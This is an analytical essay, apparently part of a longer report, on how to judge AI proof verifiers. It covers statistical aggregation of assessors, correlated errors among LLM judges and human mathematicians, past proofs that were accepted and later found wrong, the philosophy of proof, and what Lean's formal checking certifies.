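The method infers reliability from agreement with other assessors, which *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes as "a popularity contest for labels". What is supposed to make popularity informative is the assumption that errors are independent once the truth is given. If y is a proof's true status and x₁, …, x_M are the verdicts of M assessors, then

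P(x₁, …, x_M | y) = P(x₁ | y) × … × P(x_M | y).

Under this assumption, assessors agree more often than chance only because they are all responding to the truth. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) concedes that the model simplifies reality but says it has proved very useful.

The data can determine the unknowns only if they supply at least as many independent numbers, called degrees of freedom, as there are unknowns. With R assessors and one set of proofs, there are 2R + 1 unknowns: two error rates for each assessor and the share of proofs that are valid. There are 2^R possible combinations of verdicts, and their frequencies must add up to 100%, so the data supply 2^R − 1 degrees of freedom. Two assessors give five unknowns but only three degrees of freedom, which is not enough. Three assessors give seven of each.

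Hui and Walter found a way to manage with two assessors by using two populations. For proofs, these could be one set written by a weak model and another by a strong model. The six unknowns are:

- the verifier's false acceptance rate α₁ and false rejection rate β₁
- the graders' false acceptance rate α₂ and false rejection rate β₂
- the share of valid proofs in each set, θ₁ and θ₂.

Each set gives a two-by-two table of verdicts with three degrees of freedom, so there are six in total. For example, the share of proofs in set i that both assessors accept is

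θᵢ(1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) + (1 − θᵢ)α₁α₂.

Besides independence, the method requires that θ₁ and θ₂ differ and that each assessor's error rates are the same in both sets. The second requirement is doubtful for proofs, since a strong model's mistakes are probably harder to spot than a weak model's. The equations also have another solution, in which the valid and invalid labels are swapped and good assessors come out as bad ones. Hui and Walter rule it out by assuming that the standard test is better than chance.

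Their example shows that the method can work. They used data on two skin tests for tuberculosis from a school district and a sanatorium, and estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The cultures gave them an outside standard to check the estimates against, and without it the estimates would rest on the method's assumptions.

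If the assumptions fail, the estimates can be badly wrong while the model fits the data perfectly. Suppose that the verifier and the graders are both fooled by the same flaw in 10% of invalid proofs. Each also accepts about 5.6% of the other invalid proofs, independently, which brings each one's false acceptance rate to 15%. Both independently reject 5% of valid proofs. One set is 60% valid and the other 80%. With samples large enough to ignore random variation, Hui and Walter's method gives these results:

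| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate of each | 15% | 5.0% |
| False rejection rate of each | 5% | 5.0% |
| Valid proofs in set 1 | 60% | 64.5% |
| Valid proofs in set 2 | 80% | 82.2% |

The method misses two-thirds of the false acceptances. When both assessors accept an invalid proof, it gets the same pair of verdicts as a valid one, so the model mostly counts it as valid. The model's six unknowns also use up all six degrees of freedom, leaving none to test the independence assumption.

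With four or more assessors, there are enough spare degrees of freedom to check whether the statistical model fits. Walter and Irwig warn that this check may have little power to detect a problem, and that a bad fit can have other causes. The check also fails in the flawed world, where all the assessors agree, because a model in which no assessor makes errors fits their verdicts perfectly, however many assessors there are.

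Walter and Irwig's own data show that a high estimated error rate can be hard to interpret. Three radiologists independently read chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Under the model, the readers missed an estimated 24%, 36% and 25% of the cases of thickening in the lining of the lungs. The second reader might have been less accurate or used different criteria, but Walter and Irwig note that the results are also consistent with the other two making the same mistakes. A verifier could likewise get a misleadingly high estimated error rate because it catches errors that two similar graders overlook.

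### Why verifiers and graders share errors

Walter and Irwig expected clinicians with similar training to misclassify the same patients. Mathematicians also have similar training, and some flaws are harder to see than others, so graders working separately can miss the same flaw. Training a verifier on their grades makes it more likely to repeat their mistakes. Different AI verifiers can also make the same errors, because developers train them on overlapping text and give them similar instructions.

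*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that language models share errors on other tasks. It compared 71 models' answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected from random choice. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

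Kim and colleagues also used models as judges, marking other models' answers against the judge's own. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because the judge gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because the judge marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong. Agreement scores would likewise understate the accuracy of a proof verifier that is better than its graders.

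Judges can make the same errors because of shared habits as well as shared ignorance. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of automated judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Possible causes include reading the rubric too literally, being reluctant to give top marks, and not knowing the human raters' unstated conventions. The data were not enough to tell these causes apart. In proof grading, one such convention might be which routine steps an author may omit.

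Medical researchers sometimes model shared errors. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep and goats, includes terms for the dependence between two antibody tests because both measure the same biological process. A developer could do the same for two verifiers built on language models, but each extra term adds another unknown, and the table of verdicts still cannot reveal a mistake that all the verifiers make.

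### What a majority vote adds

One way to reduce errors is to use several assessors and go with the majority. The classic argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of assessors each have the same probability, above one-half, of being right, and their errors are independent. Then the majority is more likely to be right than a single assessor, and its probability of being right approaches 100% as the panel grows.

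The improvement can be large. For five assessors who are each right 90% of the time, the probability that at least three are right is

10(0.9)³(0.1)² + 5(0.9)⁴(0.1) + (0.9)⁵ = 0.991.

The majority is wrong on fewer than 1% of proofs, compared with 10% for each assessor.

Now suppose that all five assessors fail together on 5% of proofs. Each is still 90% accurate overall if it is right 94.7% of the time on the other proofs, independently of the rest. The majority is then almost always right on those other proofs and always wrong on the 5%, so its accuracy is 94.9%. It makes about six times as many mistakes as the independent panel. Adding more assessors that fail on the same 5% cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 95%.

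| | Independent errors | Shared failure on 5% of proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each assessor | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement between two assessors | 82% | 90.5% |
| Proofs with a unanimous verdict | 59% | 77% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | About 1 in 59,000 | About 1 in 15 |

The worse panel agrees more. A developer who chose between these panels by their agreement would pick the one with the shared blind spot.

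Over 97% of the worse panel's wrong majority verdicts are also unanimous. This limits what graders can achieve by discussing their disagreements, as they did for ProofBench, or by bringing in a third expert, as they did for QEDBench. Both procedures correct only mistakes that at least one grader avoided, so unanimous mistakes stay in the reference labels. A validation therefore also has to audit some of the unanimous verdicts.

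The blind spot in this example is realistic in size. It gives a correlation of 0.47 between two assessors' errors, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always err together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.56 for three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5), though their task was to pick the better of two responses, not to check proofs. The models were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% if their errors had been independent.

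Hossain and colleagues summarise the loss with an effective number of judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, it is

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Hossain and colleagues' main panel had ten judges, made by running five smaller models with two prompts each. With an average correlation of 0.21, the ten are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and the three frontier models to only 1.4. The formula describes how much the average of the votes varies, and they caution that it does not predict the accuracy of a majority. When they combined six frontier models with five smaller ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. Adding weaker judges for variety can therefore lower accuracy overall.

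These correlations depend on the reference labels. If a label is wrong, three accurate judges will all disagree with it, and the analysis will count this as a shared error. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random hardly changed the correlation among the ten judges in the main panel, but those judges were wrong on more than a third of the items. For judges that differ from the labels on only 8% of items, a few bad labels could account for a noticeable part of the correlation.

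### Several votes from one model

Many verifiers take several votes from a single model. *TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland et al., 2026) tests models on 300 theorems from research papers in theoretical computer science. Its verifier calls Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash four times on each model's proof, with the published proof for comparison, and accepts the model's proof if at least three of the calls do.

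The four votes differ only through randomness in how the model generates text. For any given proof, the model has some probability q of accepting it on a single call. Even if the calls are independent given q, the probability that the rule accepts the proof is

4q³(1 − q) + q⁴.

If the model accepts an invalid proof 30% of the time, the voting rule accepts it only 8% of the time, so voting helps a lot. But if the model nearly always misses the flaw and accepts the proof 95% of the time, the rule accepts it 98.6% of the time, so voting makes the mistake more likely. Whether or not a proof is valid, the rule accepts it more often than a single call would if the model's acceptance rate for that proof is above about 77%, and less often if the rate is below that. More votes bring the result closer to the model's usual verdict on the proof, which may be wrong.

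Using judges from different training runs of one model may not help much either. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same model with different random seeds, and their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge to the panel raised the effective number of judges by only 0.11.

*TCS-BENCH* provides more direct evidence from proofs. In a separate part of the project, a model critiques each proof several times. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted a proof it had written, the critiques were unanimous 93.4% of the time. Repeated calls therefore rarely added new information, though this figure doesn't show how many of the proofs were wrong. Paparas and colleagues conclude that a model is a poor judge of its own proofs, and they use a different model as the critic. The critics separate correct from incorrect proofs fairly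 well, giving a randomly chosen correct proof a better score than an incorrect one about 85% to 90% of the time. However, the critics and the benchmark's verifier are all Gemini models. If the verifier supplied the labels for this comparison, some of the apparent success could come from shared errors.

Paparas and colleagues compared their verifier with human experts and report an accuracy of more than 90% on 50 correct and 50 incorrect proofs. They call this set held out, but they also describe optimising the verifier's prompt on a set with the same composition. If the two sets are the same, accuracy on new proofs could be lower. An accuracy above 90% also allows up to nine mistakes on these 100 proofs. If all nine were false acceptances, the verifier would have accepted 18% of the incorrect proofs.

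Varying the prompt should give more independent votes than repeating it. The panel of 12 calls that Naik and colleagues built uses eight different prompts, with one general prompt repeated five times. In their earlier search for prompts that detect errors, two prompts gave opposite verdicts on 51% of the problems. No single prompt found every error. The strictest correctly identified 108 of the 140 proofs, while 12 prompts together identified all but three. These results are a best case because the researchers had refined the prompts on the same proofs.

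The final panel accepts a proof that gets eight of 12 votes. Five votes come from a general prompt and seven from specialised prompts. If the general prompt reliably misses a flaw, the proof passes when just three of the seven specialised prompts miss it too. All 12 votes come from one model, so a gap in that model's mathematical knowledge could affect every prompt at once.

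## When agreement among mathematicians is evidence of truth

Most reference labels come from mathematicians, so a verifier's agreement score is only as informative as their judgement. In experiments, mathematicians almost always agree that a short argument with a false step is invalid, but they often disagree about how much an author may leave out. A harder problem is that expert readers have sometimes agreed for years that an invalid proof was valid.

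### How mathematicians judge short proofs

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) watched eight mathematics professors think aloud as they judged number theory arguments. Four of the arguments try to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then n is divisible by 3. Selden and Selden had earlier given these four to undergraduates, and Weber presented them as student work. Weber presented four harder arguments as submissions to an expository journal.

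He had written one of the harder arguments himself, with a flaw in it. It is meant to prove that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, which is true. Suppose there are only finitely many such primes. Multiply them together and add 4 to get a number a, which also leaves remainder 1. The argument then relies on the claim that every number that leaves remainder 1 has a prime factor that does too. None of the primes in the product divides a, so this claim would give a contradiction. But the claim is false, because 21 leaves remainder 1 and its prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave remainder 3. All eight mathematicians rejected the argument.

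The eight mathematicians disagreed most about a five-line student argument that goes from n × n = 3x straight to "3 divides n". This step follows from a standard theorem that a prime which divides a product must divide one of the factors. All eight recognised the theorem, but they didn't know whether the student was allowed to use it. One pointed out that the exercise would be silly if the class had already covered the theorem. Five called the argument invalid, two called it valid, and one said it depended on what the student had seen.

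In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) gave 12 mathematicians at Loughborough University five of Weber's arguments and a new one that derives the integral of 1/x as a limit of the formula for other powers of x.

| Argument | Weber's eight mathematicians | Inglis and Alcock's 12 mathematicians |
|---|---|---|
| Student argument with false algebra | 8 invalid | 12 invalid |
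| Student argument that assumes its conclusion | 8 invalid | 12 invalid |
| Argument about primes with a false claim | 8 invalid | 12 invalid |
| Awkwardly written proof by contradiction | 7 valid, 1 invalid | 7 valid, 5 invalid |
| Student argument that relies on an unstated theorem | 2 valid, 5 invalid, 1 undecided | 5 valid, 7 invalid |
| Integral of 1/x as a limit | Not used | 6 valid, 6 invalid |

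Across the two studies, 20 mathematicians gave 60 verdicts on the three clearly flawed arguments and never accepted one. The 18 first-year undergraduates whom Inglis and Alcock also tested accepted these arguments in 28 of 54 verdicts, so the flaws were not obvious to everyone. If the mathematicians' 60 verdicts were independent, their false acceptance rate would be below about 5% with 95% confidence. But the verdicts concern only three arguments, each under ten lines long, so this limit does not apply to research papers.

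On the other three arguments, the 12 mathematicians split almost evenly. Two of them picked at random would agree on about 73% of the six verdicts. A verifier that always gave the majority verdict would match a randomly chosen mathematician only 78% of the time. So a verifier can disagree with a mathematician on over 20% of verdicts in a set like this even if it catches every false step.

### False steps and missing steps

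Inglis and Alcock offer two explanations for the even splits. Some mathematicians may have spotted a problem that the others missed, and a short conversation should then resolve the disagreement. Or they may differ on how much an author must spell out, so they could agree about every step and still give opposite verdicts.

Their participants' comments fit the second explanation better. One rejected the proof by contradiction because its ingredients were in the wrong order. Another worried that the integral argument was circular, because textbooks often define the logarithm by that integral, but said she would "bet it works". A third thought it was probably valid but relied on many hidden assumptions.

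In a larger study, *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge one argument from undergraduate calculus, and again found substantial disagreement. Most of those who had accepted the argument did not change their verdict when shown a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. This suggests that most had not simply overlooked a false step, although some people defend any verdict once they have given it. Applied mathematicians were also more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, which suggests that standards differ between fields.

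The disagreement is narrower than these splits suggest. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that more than 98% agreed on each of the three typical proofs, while 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% accepted a visual one. The participants knew that colleagues might disagree about the two unusual arguments. Inglis and Alcock deliberately included arguments whose validity is contestable, so their 73% does not estimate how often mathematicians agree in general.

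Disputes about gaps also occur in research. Greiffenhagen, in *Checking Correctness in Mathematical Peer Review*, interviewed 95 journal editors and collected more than 100 referee reports. Referees sometimes disagreed over whether an argument's gaps were substantial enough to stop it from being a proof. The editors thought peer review "adds a bit of certainty" but does not guarantee correctness.

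What counts as a gap in a proof has also changed over time. According to Discover, David Hilbert showed in the late 19th century that many of Euclid's proofs depend on axioms that Euclid never stated. For example, Euclid's first construction uses a point where two circles meet, but none of his axioms guarantees that they do. The theorems were true, and Hilbert supplied the missing axioms. In *Mathematical mistake/error-rates limit our understanding of rare risks*, Gwern distinguishes cases like this from errors that anyone would recognise.

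Labelling validity and completeness separately keeps graders from confusing the two, provided that graders who call a step false also give evidence that it is false. The labels should leave out opinions about a proof's other qualities. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein found widespread disagreement about how precise, intricate, useful and beautiful a single proof was.

Sometimes a gap turns out to be a serious error. In 1993, Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to great applause. A reviewer found a significant flaw, which took Wiles about a year to fix. Graders who call a gap acceptable should therefore be able to fill it on request.

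### How authors and style influence verdicts

Six of the eight mathematicians in Weber's study said they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's. Four said they were more likely to assume a dubious step was wrong if a student had written it. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* reports an experiment in which nine mathematicians judged six arguments, some attributed to students and others to mathematicians. Their evaluations of identical arguments changed with the supposed author.

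It is partly reasonable for graders to consider who wrote a proof, because a student may not yet be allowed to use a theorem that a researcher can take for granted. An odd step is also more likely to be right if a good mathematician wrote it. But when graders accept a proof because they trust its author, their agreement mostly shows that they share an opinion of the author.

Readers have also been able to use good writing as a clue that a proof is correct. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao says that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer and would emphasise the wrong things, but "AI has broken that signal". A language model can write an invalid proof in the style of an expert. If graders have relied on style without realising it, their record on human proofs will overstate how well they judge AI-written ones. Tao's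 remark is an observation, but a developer could measure the effect by giving some graders a polished version of a flawed argument and others a clumsy version.

### Accepted proofs that turned out to be wrong

In 1879, the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Kempe removed a country with at most five neighbours, coloured the rest of the map, and put the country back. If its neighbours used all four colours, he had to free one. For example, he would start from a blue neighbour, follow the connected chain of blue and yellow countries, and swap the two colours along it.

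One such swap always leaves a valid colouring. But with five neighbours, Kempe sometimes needed two swaps, and he assumed that they could not interfere with each other. Mathematicians generally accepted the proof for 11 years. In 1890, Percy Heawood published a map of 25 countries on which either swap works alone but doing both fails. Kempe conceded the error. Heawood used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are enough, and in 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the original theorem with the help of a computer. Kempe's readers had accepted a faulty proof of a true theorem, so no search for a map that needs five colours could have revealed their mistake.

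The Italian school of algebraic geometry went wrong more gradually. From the late 19th century, Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques, Francesco Severi and others classified surfaces defined by polynomial equations, relying more and more on geometric intuition. Many of their results were right, but some later ones were wrong. In 1946, Severi claimed to prove that a surface of degree six can have at most 52 nodes, points where the surface pinches like the tip of a double cone. In 1996, Wolf Barth constructed a surface of degree six with 65 nodes.

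Oscar Zariski, who had trained in Rome, became dissatisfied with the rigour of the Italian school's proofs while writing a survey of algebraic geometry that he published in 1935. He and others then rebuilt the field on algebraic foundations. The Italian geometers had learned the same methods and shared the same intuitions, so their agreement was weak evidence that a proof was valid.

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, described two errors of his own in a 2014 essay, *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*. He found one of them while lecturing in 1999–2000 on a paper he had written in the early 1990s. The proof of a key lemma was wrong, and the lemma could not be saved as stated, though a weaker one was enough for the applications. Several groups had studied the paper in seminars since 1993 and used it in their own work, but none had noticed the mistake.

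The other error was in a paper from around 1990 by Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov. In 1998, Carlos Simpson published an argument implying that its main result was false. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky believed this until 2013. Other mathematicians stopped using the result, but nobody challenged the two men. Voevodsky blamed a system of trust based on reputation, in which people rarely check a difficult argument in detail if it comes from a respected author and resembles arguments they already accept.

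Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. The Indian Express recounts that after years of review, the referees for *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify the whole proof, though their chairman said he was 99% certain it was correct. Hales turned to formal proof to settle the matter.

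Graders of proof datasets should also be able to answer "could not determine". One of the arguments in Weber's study was adapted from a published proof about odd perfect numbers. Three of his eight mathematicians could not decide whether it was valid, and a fourth said only that it was "probably valid". If a developer forces such readers to choose, their guesses will be recorded in the dataset as if they were firm judgments.

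These cases are famous because the errors were important, so they don't show how often accepted proofs are wrong. Trust in experts can also be well placed. In 2019, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Vice that no human knew every detail of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and that mathematicians accepted it because "the elders" had approved it. In September 2026, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic announced that its Claude model had formalised a simplified version of Wiles's proof in Lean. If that formalisation is sound, the experts were right that the theorem is true.

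### What "correct" could mean for a verifier

Weber (2015) treats "proof" as a set of criteria that usually go together. Among other things, a proof convinces its readers, proceeds by deduction, lets a reader fill in every gap, and has the formal approval of other mathematicians. Kempe's argument convinced mathematicians and had their approval, but nobody could have filled its gap. A developer therefore has to decide which of these criteria the verifier's verdict is about, and philosophers disagree about which is fundamental.

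In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians become more confident in a theorem as colleagues read its proof, retell it, look for weaknesses, find other proofs and use the result. They argued that a written proof alone does not produce this confidence. They doubted that formal proofs about computer programs could ever produce it, because such proofs are too long and tedious for anyone to read and discuss.

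On this view, a verifier should predict the verdict that mathematicians would reach after years of reading and using a proof. A typical reference label is a poor substitute for that verdict because it comes from one or two people who read the proof once and never use it.

The best reply is that this process explains why mathematicians trust a proof, not what makes it valid. If acceptance made a proof correct, Kempe's 1879 proof would have been correct until Heawood found a fault in it in 1890. But the fault had been there from the start. De Millo and his co-authors could answer that they meant only that the process is reliable in the long run. In that case, acceptance is evidence of correctness, and its strength depends on how well the process works for the proofs in question. It did not work well enough for Hales's proof, which the referees could not fully check.

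Jody Azzouni took the opposite approach in *The Derivation-Indicator View of Mathematical Practice* (2004). He argued that an informal proof indicates an underlying derivation that a machine could check, and that this explains why mathematicians agree so readily. Inglis and Alcock's results cast doubt on whether they do. However, the mathematicians in their study disagreed about gaps and presentation, and none accepted the arguments with false steps, so much of the agreement Azzouni wanted to explain remains.

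One of his critics, Yehuda Rav, objected in 2007 that mathematicians follow the meaning of an argument, not a derivation they have never seen. Weber's observations support Rav's account of how mathematicians read. His participants judged 225 individual statements and accepted 122 of them immediately without comment. They accepted another 77 after some thought, but constructed a full subproof for only 15 of these. They relied on an informal argument for 33 and on examples for 19, and in two cases a single example was enough. Fenner Tanswell raised another problem in 2015: one informal proof can correspond to many different derivations, so it is unclear which one the proof indicates.

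A defender of Azzouni can reply that the derivation sets the standard even if readers never think about it. Someone who accepts a proof because of intuition and examples is still wrong if nobody could expand the argument into a derivation. It need not matter which derivation the proof indicates, as long as there is at least one. "Correct" would then mean that the argument can be expanded into a derivation of the theorem the problem asked for, so a derivation unrelated to the argument would not count. The developer still has to decide how much a reader may add to an argument before it becomes a different one.

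Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a deeper doubt about whether there is any standard beyond agreement. Kripke presents the argument as one suggested to him by Wittgenstein's writing, without endorsing it. Suppose someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", which gives the same answers as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every earlier sum the person has done fits both rules. Kripke's Wittgenstein concludes that no fact about the person determines which rule they meant, and that we say people are following a rule when their answers agree with those of their community.

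The same doubt applies to rules of inference. If a step counts as valid only because mathematicians agree that it does, a verifier that rejects a proof they all accept might seem wrong by definition.

Kripke rejects this reading and says his Wittgenstein does not define the right answer as the one most people would give. Simon Blackburn and Paul Boghossian pointed out that a community's past answers are limited, just as one person's are, so they also fit both "plus" and "quus". The most useful reply for verification is that a community can misapply its own rules. Kempe's readers already accepted every rule needed to show that his two swaps fail on Heawood's map. Even if agreement fixes the elementary rules, "correct" can still mean what those rules give when someone applies them carefully at every step, so a unanimous verdict on a long proof can be wrong.

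### Testing whether agreement tracks the truth

Agreement is evidence that a proof is valid only if it is more likely when the proof is valid than when it is not. For a proof that every reader accepts,

odds of validity afterwards = odds beforehand × P(all accept | valid) / P(all accept | invalid).

Suppose each of three readers independently accepts 95% of valid proofs and 10% of invalid ones. All three are then about 860 times as likely to accept a valid proof as an invalid one (0.857/0.001). If a proof was equally likely to be valid or invalid beforehand, the chance that it is invalid after all three accept it is about 0.1%. Now suppose that 5% of invalid proofs contain a flaw that none of the readers can see, and that the readers still independently accept 10% of the other invalid proofs. The ratio falls to about 17, and the chance that the accepted proof is invalid rises to nearly 6%.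 If the readers follow the author's reputation and would accept the proof whether or not it was valid, the ratio is 1 and their agreement provides no evidence of validity.

A developer can make agreement stronger evidence by having readers use different methods. One reader could check a proof line by line, another could test each lemma on small cases, and another could look for absurd consequences. A flaw that one method tends to miss is then less likely to get past all of them, though they may still rely on the same false lemma from the literature. The developer should assign the methods, because readers' accounts of how they read can be unreliable. Weber's participants said they first read through a proof for its overall structure, but when Inglis and Alcock tracked eye movements, their mathematicians took on average half of their reading time to reach the last line.

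Readers should also give their verdicts before hearing anyone else's. Buzzard complained that mathematicians often don't check a paper once a respected colleague has cited it, so ten acceptances may rest on one reading. Separate verdicts prevent this, and hiding the author's name keeps readers from deferring to the author. Neither helps when readers have the same training, as the Italian geometers did.

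Unanimous acceptance is more convincing if readers had something to gain by finding an error. One of Weber's participants admitted that he does not read the proofs in journal papers if he is already convinced of the result. A reward for finding errors makes it less likely that a flaw survived because nobody looked. It can also encourage false alarms, so the developer should pay only for errors that someone else confirms.

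Mathematicians can miss an error in a proof even when they have every reason to find it. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis describe how American and Japanese topologists obtained contradictory results about the same object. The two groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group later obtained a new proof supporting the American result, which made that result more likely to be right but did not show that the original American proof was valid.

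Another test is whether readers change their minds when they see a counterexample. Someone who accepted the argument about primes should withdraw that verdict on seeing that 21 = 3 × 7. A developer should also show readers some invalid counterexamples, such as 15, which is irrelevant to the claim because it leaves remainder 3. Readers who track validity will change their verdicts only for valid counterexamples, while those who give in to any objection will also change them for invalid ones. This test can expose stubbornness and deference, but it needs a known counterexample. It also does not settle whether a gap in a proof is acceptable, because a true statement has no counterexample even if its proof is inadequate.

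Finally, a result may survive use in other work. This is evidence that it is true, because people who use a false theorem may eventually derive something that contradicts a known result. It is weaker evidence that the proof is correct. Kempe's theorem was true, so no correct deduction from it could have exposed the flaw in his argument. Voevodsky's lemma was false, but it survived years of use because a weaker version was enough for the applications.

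Later work can inherit an error from a result it relies on. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts and withdrew three the next day. According to The Indian Express, a sign error in one manuscript had invalidated an argument and a construction that the other two used. Their use of the first manuscript was therefore not independent evidence that it was correct. Later use of a result is good evidence for it only when the mathematicians using it prove it again or check its consequences against facts they know independently.

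## Using formal proof as a standard that does not rest on graders

A formal checker's verdict does not depend on whether mathematicians agree, but it applies to formal proofs. An AI verifier reads informal proofs, so a developer has to work out what a formal result shows about an informal argument.

### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, every expression has a type. A statement is a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type, called a proof term. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The documentation of Rocq, a related proof assistant, describes the kernel as a type checker, which confirms that the proof term has the type the theorem requires.

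Here is the theorem that n is even if n² is even, with a Lean version of the full proof:

```lean
theorem even_of_even_sq (n : ℤ) (h : Even (n ^ 2)) : Even n := by
  by_contra hn
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := Int.not_even_iff_odd.mp hn
  have hodd : Odd (n ^ 2) := ⟨2 * k ^ 2 + 2 * k, by rw [hk]; ring⟩
  exact Int.not_even_iff_odd.mpr hodd h
```

The first line states the theorem that an integer n is even, given a hypothesis h that n² is even. In Mathlib, "Even n" means that n = r + r for some r, and "Odd n" means that n = 2k + 1 for some k. The next four lines prove the theorem by contradiction. If n is not even, then n = 2k + 1 for some k, so n² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which is odd and contradicts h.

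Lean gets from this text to a verdict in stages, which the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes:

1. Lean parses the text.
2. It translates the statement and the proof into a much simpler core language. This is called elaboration. Commands such as "ring" are tactics, small programs that each build part of the proof term.
3. The kernel checks that the finished term has the type given by the statement.

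The user can then run "#print axioms" to list the axioms the proof depends on. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the list should contain at most three standard axioms. These let Lean treat equivalent statements as equal, choose an element from any nonempty collection, and treat related objects as equal when forming a quotient. Any other axiom is an extra assumption. The list also shows whether the proof relies on "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof, even if it appears only in an earlier lemma.

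*Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that users don't have to trust a tactic, however complicated it is, because the kernel checks the term that the tactic produces. However, in a Lean forum exchange (Nowak, Bailey and Böving, 2025), Böving points out that elaboration could mistranslate a statement, in which case the kernel would correctly check a proof of the wrong theorem.

If the kernel works properly, its acceptance of a proof certifies that the formal statement follows from Lean's logic, the definitions it uses and the listed axioms. It doesn't certify that the statement means what its author intended or that the theorem is worth proving. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich makes the point about worth in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, noting that Lean will certify that 17 + 18 = 35.

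Lean's kernel catches the mistake of proving the converse. The theorem is that if n² is even, then n is even. Written in Lean, the converse argument becomes a term that turns a proof that n is even into a proof that n² is even. Lean accepts that term as a proof of the converse and rejects it as a proof of the theorem.

### What a formal result shows about an informal proof

If a developer wants to label an informal proof without asking a grader, how Lean can help depends on what someone has formalised.

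| Formal result | What follows for the informal proof |
|---|---|
| Lean accepts a proof of the theorem | The theorem is true, but the informal proof may be valid or invalid |
| Lean accepts a disproof of the theorem | The informal proof is invalid, and so is every other proof of the theorem |
| Lean accepts a faithful step-by-step translation | The informal proof is valid |
| Nobody manages to formalise the informal proof | Nothing definite |

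All of this assumes that the formal statement says the same as the informal one.

A formal proof of a theorem shows very little about whether a particular argument for it is valid. The Lean proof above shows that the theorem is true, but the converse argument is still invalid. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Propositions*, Lean also treats any two proofs of the same statement as interchangeable, so its acceptance of a theorem does not single out one argument for it.

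A formal disproof of a claim shows that every attempted proof of it is invalid. For example, Lean can check that 6 is a counterexample to the claim that 4 divides every even number, and a developer can then label a thousand attempted proofs of that claim as invalid without reading any of them. But the developer can use these labels to measure only how often a verifier accepts invalid proofs, not how often it rejects valid ones. A verifier could also score well by trying n = 6 and ignoring the proofs, so it may do worse on flawed proofs of true theorems.

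Disproving a general claim inside an argument can show that the argument is invalid, even if its theorem is true. For example, Weber's argument about primes reaches a true theorem but relies on a false claim, and Lean can check that 21 is a counterexample to that claim. The method works less well on claims inside a proof by contradiction. Any claim follows from a contradictory assumption, so no such claim can be refuted while the assumption stands.

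An attempt to formalise a proof can fail because the proof has a gap, because Mathlib lacks the definitions it needs, or because the translator is weak. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Gui, Yang and Shi, 2026) tested seven AI systems on translating informal theorems and their proofs into Lean. The strongest system overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced a fully correct translation for only 17% to 23% of the problems in miniF2F, a set of competition and course exercises, depending on how the proof was worded. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's rate rose from 1.2% to 12.7% when another model rephrased the input. If proofs were labelled "invalid" whenever formalisation failed, the label would mostly reflect the translator's ability and would sometimes change with the proof's wording.

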